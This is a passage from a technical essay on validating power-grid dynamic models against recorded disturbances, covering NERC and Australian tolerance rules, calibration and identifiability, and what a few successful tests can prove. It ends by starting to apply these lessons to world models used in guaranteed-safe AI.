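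The simulation also helped correct an error in the initial report, which had placed the Kemano trip about seven seconds after the line failed. The recordings and the simulation showed that it happened after about 2.3 seconds.

WECC's main study put control-room data into a planning case. *System Dynamic Model Validation using Real-Time Models and PMU Data*, by Shetye, Jang and Overbye (2018) of Texas A&M University, did the reverse, adding the planners' dynamic data to a control-room model. The paper does not name the grid, but its simulation includes a capacitor trip at 3.3 seconds and a reactor insertion at 6.3 seconds, and WECC lists the same two actions at 2.3 and 5.3 seconds. The researchers recommend starting a run with at least one undisturbed second, which would account for the difference. The two studies probably used the same event, so they are not independent evidence about how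 accurate grid models are.

Shetye and colleagues started from a snapshot of the grid taken eight minutes before the disturbance. They could match dynamic models to 92 percent of the generation but to none of the loads, so they used simpler models for the loads. Their simulation without the disturbance failed because the frequency swung when it should have stayed steady. One cause was that some hydroelectric units were absorbing power at the time, but their governor models represented them as producing it.

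Another cause was a wrong rating of 4 MVA for a 240-megawatt unit in the control-room model. Dynamic models express inertia relative to the rating, so with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, the unit's spinning rotor would have stored only 16 megajoules. The researchers replaced suspicious ratings with 1.1 times the unit's capacity, in this case 264 MVA, which would raise the stored energy to 1,056 megajoules, 66 times as much. The error had caused no trouble in the control room, where nobody used the model for dynamic simulations.

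After these corrections, the undisturbed run stayed flat. The data were therefore consistent enough to use, but they may not have been accurate, because the new ratings came from a rule of thumb.

The researchers then measured how much the starting conditions mattered. With an unadjusted planning case for the right year and load level, the lowest simulated frequency was off by almost 0.1 hertz. If the event was the one WECC studied, that error was about a third of the drop in frequency. Starting from the snapshot made the simulation much more accurate, and replacing summer dynamic data with spring data improved it further.

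The worst voltage mismatch arose because the simulation left out two switching events. At one substation, the recorded voltage dropped twice while the simulated voltage did not. The researchers searched the records again and found that a capacitor had tripped and a reactor had been switched in. Adding both events to the simulation removed much of the error.

### Frequency in the Eastern Interconnection

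Planners in the Eastern Interconnection also overestimated how many generators would respond to a fall in frequency. *Large-scale Interconnection Power System Model Sanity Check, Tuning and Validation* (You and Liu, 2020) reports that the original planning model had an unrealistically high share of responsive governors. This was the main reason measured frequency settled much lower than simulated frequency after a generator was lost.

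Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Dynamic Model Validation with Governor Deadband on the Eastern Interconnection* (2014) had corrected a different part of the governor model by adding deadbands. The simulated response then closely matched measurements from across the grid.

Adding deadbands to the model and turning off inactive governors both weaken the simulated response, so a good match with one frequency recording does not show how much of the error each correction explains. Comparing small and large disturbances would help separate them, because a deadband removes a large share of a governor's response to a small dip but much less of its response to a deep one, while an inactive governor does not respond to either.

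### What MOD-033-3 requires

Under MOD-033-3, each planning coordinator makes two comparisons for its part of the grid, normally at least once every 24 months. It compares the power flow model with actual steady conditions, and the dynamic model with a recorded "dynamic local event", a disturbance that measurably affected the coordinator's area, even if it began elsewhere. The coordinator decides how large a difference is acceptable and how to resolve larger ones. The organisations that operate the grid have 30 days to provide their data or reply that they do not have them.

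NERC explains that the events used for dynamic comparisons should be no more than 24 months apart, and that the coordinator then has 24 months from each event to finish the comparison. Despite the 24-month limit, if an error enters the model just after one event, the comparison with the next event might not be finished for four years, or longer if no suitable disturbance occurs. NERC allowed this time because events are unpredictable and the simulations are complex.

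The standard does not require anyone to validate the model of a full interconnection. NERC reserves that task for itself or its designees. Singh argues in slides from five months earlier that validating each coordinator's area accomplishes the same thing, but this is doubtful. The growing oscillation of August 1996 involved generators and lines from Canada to California, far more than one coordinator's area. A bias too small to matter in any one area can also add up across all of them. NERC tells coordinators to work together on a wider model when an event begins outside their area, but they may choose events that began inside it instead.

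FERC found that MOD-033-3 improves on the previous version by requiring inverter-based resources in system-wide models, but NERC describes its revisions as clarifications that are "not substantive". The new wording alone will therefore probably change little. Any improvement is more likely to come from better plant models and more recorders.

### When the measurements depend on the model

Operators measure only some of the voltages and flows on the grid and infer the rest with a state estimator, a program that combines the available measurements with a network model. Its output is a convenient record of past conditions, and the Texas A&M snapshot came from a state estimator. But NERC warns that the model being validated can appear better than it is if the estimator uses that same model.

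Suppose the voltage angles at the two ends of a line differ by 10 degrees, and the estimator's model sets the line's reactance 20 percent too low. For a given flow, the angle difference is roughly proportional to the reactance. If meters record the flow but nobody measures the angles, the estimator will infer a difference of about 8 degrees. A planning model with the same wrong reactance will also give about 8 degrees, so the two figures will match because they contain the same error.

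An estimator can also fail to find a solution. In the Texas A&M study, this left a remote area out of the snapshot, although it was connected to the real grid. Shetye and colleagues found that its absence reduced the damping of the simulated oscillations and slightly changed their frequency. Someone who did not know the area was missing could have blamed the generator models.

NERC lets a coordinator skip the separate power flow comparison if its planning and operating models come from one database. The coordinator's staff must compare the state estimator's results with telemetry, investigate mismatches and correct the database. This avoids much of the work of rebuilding past conditions, but a wrong value in the database will affect both models. The check works only where there are enough independent measurements. In the example, PMUs at both ends of the line would show the real angle difference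 of 10 degrees, but the flow meters alone would not reveal the error.

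## Deciding how close a match is close enough

A simulated curve never matches a recording exactly, so someone has to decide how much difference is acceptable. The engineers who simulated the August 1996 blackout compared most of their curves by eye. Some grid operators have since set numerical limits, but North America's mandatory standards still contain none.

### Limits that each planner sets

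In 2007, FERC told NERC in Order 693 to require simulations of real events. If the output was not accurate enough, "the model shall be modified to achieve the necessary accuracy". FERC did not say what accuracy was necessary. Under MOD-033-3, the standard for comparing regional models with recorded behaviour, each planning coordinator must write its own guidelines for deciding which differences are unacceptable. In 2024, NERC was still asking planners whether they had any quantitative metrics for the accuracy of generator models.

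In its rationale for MOD-033-3, NERC gives example limits for the power flow comparison, which it took largely from an industry reference document.

| Quantity | Acceptable difference |
|---|---|
| Voltage at 500 kilovolts and above | 2% |
| Voltage at 230 to 345 kilovolts | 3% |
| Voltage at 100 to 230 kilovolts | 4% |
| Voltage at a generator | 2% |
| Real power flow | 10% or 100 megawatts |
| Reactive power flow | 20% or 200 megavars |
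| Loading of a line | 10% of its normal rating |

NERC calls these values illustrative and says a coordinator's guidelines should suit its own system. Its advice on dynamic comparisons is looser. An engineer could plot both curves on one graph and judge whether they look similar, or a coordinator could require the simulated rise time to be within 20 percent of the real one. Whatever the method, the comparison should show that "the conclusions drawn from the two results are consistent".

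### Two models that could pass

The California-Oregon Intertie was carrying about 4,350 megawatts shortly before the August 1996 blackout. Suppose a model puts the flow at 4,300 and the test allows a 10 percent error. The model passes if the real flow is between about 3,870 and 4,730 megawatts. In Venkatasubramanian and Li's simulations, the grid lost all its damping at 4,570 megawatts after the Keeler-Allston line tripped, and at 4,385 after the next failures. The acceptable range therefore includes both flows at which the grid is stable and flows at which it is about to break up.

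NERC's table gives the tolerance as "10% or 100 megawatts" without specifying whether the larger or smaller figure applies. On the intertie, 100 megawatts is much stricter than 10 percent, but even that tolerance allows a range of 4,200 to 4,400 megawatts, which includes the 4,385 at which damping disappears. On a line carrying 40 megawatts, 10 percent is 4 megawatts, while 100 megawatts is more than twice the flow.

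The limit based on a line's rating avoids this problem. If a line is rated at 1,000 megawatts, an error of 100 megawatts counts the same whether the line is nearly empty or nearly full. This suits studies of overloads but is less useful for oscillations, because a stability limit can be far below the rating.

The rise-time test has a different weakness, which is that it ignores the size of the change. Rise time is how long a curve takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its total change. Suppose that frequency falls from 60 to 59.5 hertz, where relays in the western grid start to disconnect customers. A model reproduces the shape of the fall but only 60 percent of its depth, as the standard database did for August 1996, so the simulated frequency stops at 59.7 hertz. Both curves reach 10 and 90 percent of their total change at the same moments, so their rise times are identical. The model passes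 with zero rise-time error, although it predicts that no relay will operate.

A percentage limit on frequency would not catch the mistake either, because 59.7 Hz differs from 59.5 Hz by only a third of a percent. The error is obvious only as a share of the change in frequency, which is off by 40 percent. An engineer who looked at both curves on one graph would probably notice it at once.

### Numerical limits in Australia and Northern Ireland

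AEMO's *Power System Model Guidelines* (2023) set limits for models of individual plants, most of which refer to the size of the change. The limits apply within a "transient window", which starts with the disturbance and ends when the response has returned to within 5 percent of its largest change. AEMO reissued the guidelines in September 2025, but its *Power System Model Guidelines (PSMG) and Data Sheets Consultation* (2025) describes the updates as minimal.

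Northern Ireland's grid operator uses similar figures for conventional generators in SONI's *Simulation Studies and Modelling Requirements for Compliance Demonstration* (2021).

| Feature of the response | AEMO | SONI |
|---|---|---|
| Real and reactive power | Within 10% of the total change for 95% of samples | Within 10% for 95% of samples |
| Rapid rise or fall | Within 10% of the change for 95% of samples, or less than 20 milliseconds out, whichever is easier to meet | Within 10% for 95% of samples, and less than 20 milliseconds out |
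| Oscillations between 0.1 and 5 hertz | Frequency and damping each within 10% | Frequency within 10%; the oscillation "must have damping" |
| Final value | Within 2% of the plant's capacity or 10% of the change, whichever is stricter | Within 2% of the plant's capacity |
| Linear response of a conventional generator's controls, 0.1 to 5 hertz | Size within 10%, phase within 5 degrees | Size within 10%, phase within 5 degrees |

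Small differences in wording change how accurate a model must be. Suppose a 200-megawatt plant raises its output by 10 megawatts after a frequency dip. SONI's limit on the final value is 2 percent of capacity, or 4 megawatts, so a model can meet it with an error of 40 percent of the response. AEMO's limit is 1 megawatt. Read literally, SONI's wording requires only that oscillations die away, not that they do so at the right rate. SONI is stricter than AEMO about rapid changes, because a model must meet both conditions instead of the easier one.

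AEMO applies its full limits only once a plant exists. Before that, it tests the model with the simulations in its *Dynamic Model Acceptance Test Guideline* (2024). These include balanced and unbalanced faults, a connection to a very weak grid, and randomly selected sequences of several faults. The sequences are a sensible addition after the 2016 blackout in South Australia, which involved hidden limits on repeated voltage dips. But passing these tests doesn't establish that the plant meets its performance standards, and the owner still has to validate the model against the finished plant.

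The owner does that later validation with on-site tests and continuous monitoring, since some behaviour may not show until a disturbance happens. AEMO says staged tests cannot realistically validate some of the protection systems, so there may be no measured curve for applying a 10 percent limit to these.

The Australian limits also leave plenty of room for judgement. AEMO and the local network company may relax them if changes in the network or the wind affected the measurements. For quantities inside a plant, only 90 percent of samples have to comply. If the owner of an older plant has the manufacturer's model but not the settings for that site, AEMO asks for "good engineering judgement" to find parameters that are "close enough". AEMO also admits that it is difficult to write a criterion for the timing of sudden events, so it says the response must be explainable and any inconsistency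 should be investigated.

Composite load models, the least certain part of a grid model, are exempt from numerical limits because engineers cannot run a commissioning test on all the loads in a suburb.

### Measures without a pass mark

*Wind energy generation systems* (2020), an international standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines procedures for comparing wind turbine models with measurements but leaves accuracy requirements to grid operators. It adds that the importance of each error measure depends on the type of grid and the type of study.

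In *Fault-Ride Trough Validation of IEC 61400-27-1* (2019), Honrubia-Escribano, Jiménez-Buendía and colleagues applied an earlier version of the IEC method to six commercial turbines. They subtracted the simulated curve from the measured one and calculated the mean error, the mean absolute error (which ignores the sign) and the largest error. They did this separately for the one second before the voltage dip, the dip itself and the five seconds after it.

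One test cut the voltage at a 3.46-megawatt turbine to 20 percent of normal for about half a second. In the five seconds after the dip, the mean error in reactive power was 1 percent of the turbine's rating, but the largest was 15 percent. Honrubia-Escribano and colleagues attribute the largest error to the disconnection of part of the test equipment, so it is little help in judging the model of the turbine's own controls.

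The error in real power looks less dramatic but probably matters more. It averaged 9 percent after the dip, because the generic model simplifies how the turbine controls its blades and torque. The mean error and the mean absolute error were equal, so the model was wrong in the same direction almost throughout. The IEC method only requires this error to be reported, but the model would fail AEMO's 2 percent limit if the difference persisted once the output had settled.

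The choice of time window can also hide an error. The method calculates the mean error over the whole dip, but it leaves out the first 140 milliseconds when calculating the mean absolute error and the largest error during the dip. It also leaves out the first 500 milliseconds after the dip when calculating the largest error for that period. These exclusions are reasonable because the models do not represent the fast electrical transients at those moments. But relays on the real grid often clear a fault in much less than 140 milliseconds. The July 2024 faults in Virginia each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, so all of them would have ended before the period covered by the mean absolute error and the largest error during the dip.

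VDE FNN's *Technical requirements for grid-forming capabilities* (2026) covers equipment that sets its own voltage instead of following the grid's. It allows manufacturers in Germany to use a simulation model in the certification process only if the model represents the measured properties accurately enough. The manufacturer compares a detailed model with measurements from the real unit, then compares a simpler model, meant for large system studies, with the detailed one. Both comparisons follow the same tolerance rules, so errors can accumulate. If each comparison allowed a 10 percent error, for example, the simpler model could differ from the real unit by about 20 percent and still pass.

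### What the common error measures hide

Many engineers summarise a mismatch with the root-mean-square (RMS) error. With eₙ as the difference at sample n, and N samples in total, it is:

RMS error = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) / N]

Squaring gives large differences more weight. The table applies four measures to three invented errors, each over a five-second window. The figures are percentages of the plant's rating, with the sign dropped.

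| What the model gets wrong | Mean | Mean absolute | RMS | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is 4% too high throughout | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| The plant stops completely for 0.2 seconds, but the model does not | 4% | 4% | 20% | 100% |
| The model misses a steady oscillation of 10% either way | 0% | 6.4% | 7.1% | 10% |

The mean error can be the same for a slight offset as for a plant that briefly shuts down, and it doesn't reflect the oscillation at all. The largest error does reveal the shutdown, but a single bad sample or a switch in the test equipment can produce the same figure. AEMO's allowance of 5 percent of samples protects against such glitches, but it would also excuse the shutdown, which takes up only 4 percent of the window. AEMO's separate criterion for sudden peaks and troughs has the same allowance.

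RMS error is a poor guide when the simulated curve has the right shape but is out of step with the measured one. If a simulated oscillation has the right amplitude A and frequency but lags the real one by an angle φ, the difference between them is an oscillation of amplitude 2A·sin(φ/2). At a lag of 60 degrees this equals A, so a model that reproduces the oscillation a sixth of a cycle late gets the same RMS error as one that shows no oscillation.

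The recorder may have caused the lag. Bonneville's recorder in 1996 could have delayed one channel relative to another by about 41 degrees of a cycle, which alone would create a difference 70 percent as large as the oscillation. Measuring timing separately from size avoids mistaking such a delay for an error in the oscillation's size. But an engineer who shifts one curve to improve the fit may also hide a real error in how the model represents the grid's regions swinging against each other.

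Damping is often the feature that matters most, but a percentage limit suits it badly because the result can depend on which analysis of the recording the engineer trusts. Kosterev and colleagues estimated that the last swings of August 1996 doubled in about 20 percent less time on the real grid than in their repaired model. The model would therefore fail AEMO's 10 percent limit, though AEMO intends that limit for single plants. With Hauer and Dagle's estimate of the real damping, the difference is less than 4 percent and the model would pass.

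A tolerance set as a percentage of the damping doesn't work when the damping is near zero. If the real damping is −0.5 percent and the model gives +0.5 percent, the gap is smaller than the disagreement between those two analyses, but the simulation shows the swings fading when they grow on the real grid. A more useful rule would state the tolerance in percentage points and require extra caution whenever the range includes zero.

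### Fixed limits or engineering judgement

Fixed limits make results comparable. Bonneville's engineers judged their plant models by eye, so if another utility had fewer failures, nobody could tell whether its models were better or its engineers more lenient. A common limit would remove that doubt if both utilities used the same measure and time window.

Limits are also easier to enforce, which matters because MOD-026-2 names nobody to settle a dispute over a plant's model. If the limit is a number fixed in advance, the owner knows what the model has to meet, and the planner can cite the number when refusing a model. Fixing it in advance also guards against wishful thinking, since an engineer who has spent months on a simulation may be inclined to call the match good.

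The argument for using judgement is that a general limit can reject a useful model and accept a dangerous one. The repaired 1996 model might fail a 10 percent limit on damping, even though it correctly shows the swings growing until the grid breaks up. The model with the shallow frequency dip passes the rise-time test but gives the wrong answer to the important question. An engineer who knows the purpose of a study can first check the feature that determines its conclusion.

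Fixed limits also encourage owners to aim only to meet the limit. An owner can adjust parameters until the curve falls within 10 percent without finding out why it was outside, as could have happened with the generators at Palo Verde. Relying on judgement does not prevent this, but engineers who have to explain a mismatch are more likely to find its cause.

The argument for numerical limits seems stronger for individual plants, because there are thousands of them, many of the tests are repeatable, and planners have little time to debate each model. An operator can combine limits with exceptions for unusual cases, as AEMO's rules do. Comparisons with recorded disturbances across a whole region are harder to standardise, because each disturbance tests different equipment and may matter for a different decision.

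For regional models, a planner could derive the tolerance from the decision. Suppose operators keep a margin of 200 megawatts below a stability limit. The planner varies the doubtful parameters, such as the share of motors in the load, and notes how far each change moves the simulated curve and the calculated limit. If a change lowers the limit by 300 megawatts but leaves the curve within tolerance, the tolerance is too wide for that study. This takes more work than applying 10 percent everywhere, but it makes concrete NERC's advice that the conclusions should be consistent. The planner should also write down the tolerance before looking at the comparison, because it is easy to decide afterwards that only the parts of the curve that fit are important.

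## Fitting a model to past events and trusting it on new ones

A model can match a recorded disturbance within every tolerance and still mispredict the next one. Planners use models mainly to study failures that have not happened yet, so they need to know how well a model that fits old recordings will predict new events.

### How calibration searches for parameters

When engineers calibrate a model by playback, they look for the parameters that bring the simulated power closest to the recorded power. The usual measure of the gap is the sum of squared differences over all the samples:

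J(θ) = Σ [(P_sim − P_rec)² + (Q_sim − Q_rec)²]

Here θ is the list of parameters, P is real power and Q is reactive power. The best fit is the θ for which J is smallest. *Advanced Model Validation and Calibration using Synchrophasors* (Wang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) surveys the ways of finding it, which differ mostly in what they assume.

| Method | How it searches | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
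| Least squares | Moves from a starting guess in whichever direction reduces J | The model's equations are right, and the guess is close enough to lead to the true minimum |
| Kalman filter | Treats parameters as hidden quantities and corrects them sample by sample | The engineer knows roughly how large the measurement noise and model errors are, and they usually follow a bell curve |
| Bayesian sampling | Draws values from a plausible range and keeps those whose simulations resemble the recording | The starting range is sensible |
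| Machine learning | Trains a neural network on many simulated disturbances, then uses it to estimate parameters from a recording | The real equipment behaves like something in the training simulations |

These assumptions affect the results. Wang and colleagues describe a test in which a standard Kalman filter gave strongly biased results when the noise did not follow a bell curve. In a test of Bayesian sampling with fourteen generator parameters, the starting ranges were centred only 10 percent above the true values, so part of the method's accuracy came from a good first guess.

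### When different parameters fit equally well

A parameter is identifiable if the recording contains enough information to determine it. Engineers check this with a sensitivity matrix, S. Each column belongs to one parameter and lists how much the simulated output would change at each moment if that parameter rose slightly. For small changes:

Δy ≈ S Δθ

Suppose that raising parameter A by one unit adds 4, 2 and 1 megawatts to the output at three successive moments, and raising parameter B by one unit adds 2, 1 and 0.5. A's effect is always twice B's, so raising A by one unit and lowering B by two leaves the output unchanged, and an engineer cannot tell from the recording which pair of values is right. More recordings of similar disturbances reduce the effect of noise, but A's effect is still twice B's in each of them. To separate A from B, the engineer needs a disturbance in which A's effect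 is not always twice B's.

With more than two parameters, engineers use singular value decomposition, which ranks combinations of parameters by how strongly they affect the output. The uncertainty in a combination is roughly the measurement noise divided by its singular value, so the measurements barely constrain a combination whose singular value is near zero.

Zhang, Guo and Zhu, in *Parameter Sensitivity and Dependency Analysis for the WECC Dynamic Composite Load Model*, applied this analysis to a 121-parameter version of the composite load model. They used recordings of slow voltage recoveries at a utility in the southern United States. About half the parameters had little or no effect on the output. The effects of the 70 most influential parameters overlapped so much that 35 combinations reproduced them to within 1 percent.

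Some of the overlaps were easy to explain, such as the one between the resistances of two similar types of motor. Another was between the reactance of a stalled air conditioner and the temperature at which its thermal protection finishes disconnecting it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a higher reactance reduces the current, and therefore the heating, so lowering that temperature as well produces the same disconnection.

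Modellers often hold the parameters that the data cannot determine at assumed values and fit the rest. Wang and colleagues describe a generator model with nine parameters, two of which the data could not determine. Fitting all nine gave extremely unreliable values. Fixing the two undetermined ones made the search ten times faster and the results more accurate. But the two fixed values are guesses, and they may matter in a different disturbance.

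### A threshold that no recording reached

Suppose a substation supplies 100 megawatts of home air conditioners, and its recorder has captured twenty voltage dips, none below 80 percent of normal. The model's stall threshold, like a protection setting, has no effect until a dip crosses it, so any threshold below 80 percent gives the same simulated curves for all twenty dips. J is therefore the same for all these thresholds, and the threshold's column in the sensitivity matrix is all zeros.

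No calibration method can solve this problem. A least-squares search leaves the threshold at its starting value, because changing it does not affect the fit. Bayesian sampling returns the range the engineer put in, except for any part above 80 percent that the recordings rule out. A neural network can only reproduce a pattern from its training data.

Now a fault pulls the voltage down to 55 percent. No air conditioner stalls if the stall threshold is 45 percent, but all of them do if it is 60 percent. Both values have been defaults for the composite load model, so two careful engineers could easily have chosen differently. The running air conditioners normally need about 20 megavars of reactive power. With EPRI's default values for a stalled motor, they would draw 0.55² × 0.1 / 0.02, or about 1.5 times their rating. This is roughly 150 megavars, when the grid is already short of reactive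 power.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect when they scaled one of their recordings to make the dip deeper or shallower. They had set the stall threshold at 60 percent. When the lowest voltage stayed above that, the threshold had no effect on the output. When the lowest voltage was very close to 60 percent, the threshold mattered about ten times as much as any other parameter. In much deeper dips, the threshold had very little effect because the motors would have stalled anyway. A deep dip therefore shows only that the threshold is above the lowest voltage.

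The choice of stall threshold can change the result of a real planning study. *Composite Load Model Sensitivity Study* (Ghiocel and Tenza, 2015) counted how often simulated voltages at one western utility were still below 70 percent one second after a fault. The total across all simulated failures was 78 with a stall threshold of 50 percent and 4,822 with a threshold of 80 percent. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 percent left this count at 78, but cut the number of voltages still below 80 percent after three seconds from 1,011 to 27.

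### Fitting several events at once

If one type of disturbance leaves some parameters undetermined, engineers can fit the model to several types together. Zhu, Torbunov and colleagues (2024), most of them at Brookhaven National Laboratory, tested this on the composite load model in *Diffusion Model-based Parameter Estimation in Dynamic Power Systems*. They used a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples and is best known for generating images. Theirs generates many different sets of load parameters that are consistent with a given recording, and the variation among them shows how much the recording leaves undetermined.

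The researchers estimated the 30 most influential of nearly 200 parameters. They trained one version to work from an ordinary fault alone. A second version also used a fault that disconnected electronic load and a fault that stalled air conditioners. Each version produced 1,000 sets of parameters, with these average errors:

| | One ordinary fault | Three different faults |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter error, as a share of the allowed range | 18.0% | 7.46% |
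| Power error in the ordinary fault | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |
| Power error in the fault that disconnected electronics | 0.044 | 0.0009 |
| Power error in the fault that stalled air conditioners | 0.80 | 0.0038 |

Fitting the model to three faults instead of one cut the parameter error by 58.6 percent. The model fitted to one fault reproduced that fault almost perfectly, but its power error was about 800 times as large when air conditioners stalled. Data from that ordinary fault could not determine how much of the load was air conditioners and how much was electronics, because more of one could make up for less of the other. The data also contained no information about the electrical properties of a stalled motor.

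Choosing the set that best fit the ordinary fault would have made predictions of the stalling fault worse. Of the 1,000 sets from the single-fault version, the best-fitting one had about a thirtieth of the average error on the ordinary fault, but its error on the stalling fault was 1.06, compared with an average of 0.80.

The second version was fitted partly to a stalling fault, so its low error on that fault does not show that it can predict new ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested both versions on 160 other faults, of which 100 were ordinary, 50 disconnected electronics and 10 stalled air conditioners. The version fitted to three faults stayed accurate in all three groups. This is good evidence that varied events help, but all the data came from simulations that used the same load model the researchers were fitting. A correct set of parameters therefore existed, which is not true of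 a real city's load. The researchers list noise, simplified equations and tests on real PMU recordings as future work.

In January 2025, Brookhaven National Laboratory presented WECC's modelling subcommittee with a related method that also uses several events and works in two stages. The minutes mention a planned paper but no results. The laboratory's project also relies on simulation. *Hierarchical Machine Learning-based Optimal Parameterization Scheme for WECC Composite Load Model* describes the project's aim as making the composite model behave like a large collection of simulated devices with known properties.

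Fitting several events does not guarantee correct parameters either. Wang and colleagues describe a test in which a program picked ten dissimilar faults from 39 simulated ones. Engineers fitted five parameters of a generator to all ten together, and the simulated power matched closely. But the fit moved one of the generator's reactances from 1.80 to 1.58, which was further from the true value of 1.70. Wang and colleagues warn that the method could still fail in a "characteristically unique event".

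### Errors that fitting cannot repair

In all these tests, the model had the right equations and only some of the parameter values were wrong. A model can also leave out a piece of equipment or a control, as the wind farm models did with the limits on repeated voltage dips. No choice of parameters will then reproduce the missing behaviour.

Fitting can make a model worse if the model's structure is wrong. Suppose a plant has a limiter that stops its reactive power at 100 megavars, but its model has none. In a recorded disturbance, the real output levels off at 100 while the simulated output reaches 140. A calibration program can reduce the gap by lowering the gain of the simulated voltage regulator. The model will then respond too weakly to small disturbances, and in a larger one it will still exceed 100 megavars. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the type of model, and trying the governor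 and stabilizer in their different modes, before adjusting any parameters.

In *Reinsertion-Aware Parameter Estimation of the WECC Composite Load Model*, Woo, Paduani and colleagues (2026) tested fitting the composite load model to two simulated loads. The first, of about 56 megawatts, followed the model's equations exactly. The second was a detailed simulation of local feeders, each with 91 groups of customers whose mix of appliances varied. No single composite model could represent this second load perfectly.

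Four standard methods fitted 50 parameters to one simulated fault by playback, and all of them matched the power almost exactly in both cases. In the first case, where the true parameters were known, the fitted ones were wrong by an average of 17 to 20 percent of their allowed range. The researchers then put the fitted loads back into the grid model, which restores the feedback between load and voltage that playback leaves out. The method with by far the closest playback fit then had a reactive power error of 2.77 megavars, more than three times that of a method with a worse playback fit.

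Woo and colleagues' own method adds a small model of the surrounding grid during fitting, so that the simulated load has to produce the right voltage and power. The researchers tested the fitted model on three faults not used for fitting. When the model had the right equations, the error in real power hardly changed, from 0.48 megawatts in the fitted fault to between 0.49 and 0.54 in the new ones. When the true load was instead the detailed feeders, the error rose from 0.61 to between 1.54 and 1.73 megawatts.

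The advantage over the standard methods also mostly disappeared on the new faults. Woo and colleagues report that their average errors with the detailed feeders were 19 to 34 percent lower than the best standard results, but those averages include the fault used for fitting. Over the three new faults alone, their method's average errors were 1.67 megawatts and 2.40 megavars, compared with 1.77 megawatts and 2.36 megavars for the best standard method. Three faults are too few to settle which method is better, but the result shows why a test should report results on new events separately.

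Even the case with the right equations had a threshold error like the one in the air-conditioner example. The true electronic load began to disconnect when voltage fell to 70 percent of normal and had all disconnected by 50 percent. Woo and colleagues' fitted values were 38 and 28 percent. At 60 percent voltage, half of the true electronic load would disconnect, but none of the fitted load would. The results for the three new faults were still accurate, so they did not reveal this error.

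### A real event kept aside

Tests on real recordings are rarer. *A Real Application of Measurement-Based Load Modeling in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2009) describes a load model meant to predict unseen data. Its developers checked the model against measured three-phase events. A more recent example comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large utility in the southeastern United States. In *Particle Swarm Optimization of Dynamic Load Model Parameters in Large Systems* (2025), Bennett, Kirkpatrick and Liu fitted two load models to a slow voltage recovery that 14 instruments recorded in July 2023. They then simulated another slow recovery, from 2007, which they had not used for fitting.

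Both fitted models came closer to the 2007 recording than the two models planners were already using. One of the existing models showed no delay in recovery, and the other was much too pessimistic. Bennett and colleagues compare the curves in a graph and give no error figures, but the comparison is stronger evidence than a simulated test because the 2007 load was real and included whatever the models left out.

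Both events were three-phase faults that led to slow recoveries, so the test shows little about other kinds of failure. Bennett and colleagues also kept the stall settings at values NERC had suggested, because they lacked information on realistic limits. The test therefore supports the fitted mix of loads together with those settings, but it cannot show that the settings are right.

The test also did not show which of the two models had the right structure. The composite load model has more than 130 parameters, while the other has eight, and its motors neither stay stalled nor disconnect. Both approximated the recorded voltage well, but their predictions of how much load would drop off the grid could be very different.

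### What a few successes can prove

Suppose a model passes five tests on events that nobody used to fit it. Let p be the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen event. If the events are independent, the chance of five passes in a row is (1 − p)⁵. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a model that fails on 45 percent of events.

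| Passes without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The western grid has 10 to 15 usable disturbances a year, so collecting 299 would take 20 to 30 years. Owners would have changed much of the equipment by then. Simulated tests are quicker, but the important events can be rare in simulations too. Only ten of Zhu and colleagues' 160 new faults stalled air conditioners. Even if the model passed all ten, it could still fail in up to 26 percent of such faults.

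Real disturbances are also not independent. Five recordings of switching on the same braking resistor repeat much the same test. The equipment can change between events. If a plant's stabilizer fails, earlier matches between the model and the recordings don't show how the plant will behave afterwards.

The recorded events are also not representative of the ones that planners worry about. Suppose one disturbance in a hundred is severe, and a model is accurate for all the mild ones but none of the severe ones. It would still have a 95 percent chance of passing tests against five randomly chosen disturbances.

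An event stops being a fair test of a model once engineers use it to choose that model. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure that fits a separate set of parameters to each of three events, then keeps the set with the smallest average error across all three. This is a sensible way to choose parameters, but none of the three events can then serve as an independent test of the chosen set. The same is true of a held-out event if an engineer dislikes the result, adjusts the model and checks it against that event again.

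### Reasons to trust a model beyond its tests

The 45 percent figure is for a black box about which we know only the five passes. Engineers know much more about a grid model. A generator's rotor obeys the same law of motion in small and large disturbances, so an engineer who has measured its inertia can use that value for a fault that has never happened. The laws that govern currents in a network also hold in every contingency. These laws rule out most of the ways a black box could fail.

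Physical laws constrain some parts of the model more than others. The saturation of a generator's iron core is a physical effect, but engineers represent it with a curve fitted to test data, and at Palo Verde that curve failed in conditions the tests had not reached. Physical laws place almost no constraint on protection settings. Two identical inverters can disconnect at different voltages because someone entered different settings.

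Physical knowledge can also help prevent absurd calibration results. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that each fitted parameter lies within realistic bounds and has the right relation to the others, and that the model's controls remain stable. They warn that parameters fitted without such checks can match a recording and still make the simulated system unstable under other operating conditions. These checks would not determine the right threshold in the air-conditioner example, because 45 and 60 percent are both realistic.

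Sensitivity runs can help there, because a planner can simulate the new fault with both thresholds. But varying one parameter at a time, as Ghiocel and Tenza mostly did, can miss cases in which two parameters offset each other in the recorded events but not in the new one. It would be better to simulate the new fault with many sets of parameters that all fit the recordings, such as the 1,000 sets that Zhu and colleagues' method produces. If the results differ widely, the recordings don't constrain the parameters enough to predict the response to the new fault. But every simulation uses the same equations, so none of them will show the effect of a control that the model lacks.

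Engineers also add margins and can build some caution into the fitting. In some runs, Bennett and colleagues gave double weight to errors where the simulated voltage was higher than the recorded one, which pushed the model towards pessimism. This works well for errors that grow gradually, but is less useful for a threshold, where a small difference in voltage can decide whether 100 megawatts of air conditioners keep running or all stall. In the example, the margin would have to cover about 130 megavars of extra reactive demand, and a planner who did not know that the motors could stall would have no reason to provide it.

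## Applying the practice to the world models of guaranteed-safe AI

Grid engineers can use an imperfect model partly because they keep margins and operators can step in when something goes wrong. A proof in guaranteed-safe AI also has to start from a model, in this case of the AI system's surroundings. If that model is wrong in the way the western grid's models were wrong in 1996, the system can be unsafe even if the proof has no errors.

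### What a certificate proves

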